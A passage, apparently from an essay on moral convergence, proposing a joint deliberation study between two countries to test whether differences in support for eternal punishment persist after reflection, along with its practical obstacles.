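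| Acting on the result | Some, from costly moral choices | Reforms that hurt the people who made them | Paying a large price for a moral conclusion | Whether a government adopts deliberators' advice that it dislikes |

A joint deliberation is the most practical of these tests. Researchers could recruit about 800 people in each country, enough for a good chance of detecting a five-point gap in support for eternal punishment. Each group would answer the questions, discuss them in translation with the other group for several weeks, and answer again some months later. Someone who expects convergence should predict that support would fall in both countries and any gap would shrink, while someone who thinks the difference is one of basic values should predict that the gap would remain.

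Both sides would have to agree on the reading list and the moderators, which would lead to a smaller version of Anna and Clara's argument about what good reflection is. Beijing would also have to allow the discussion. The participants would be ordinary people, but the values that mattered most after a win might be those of a few leaders who had not taken part.
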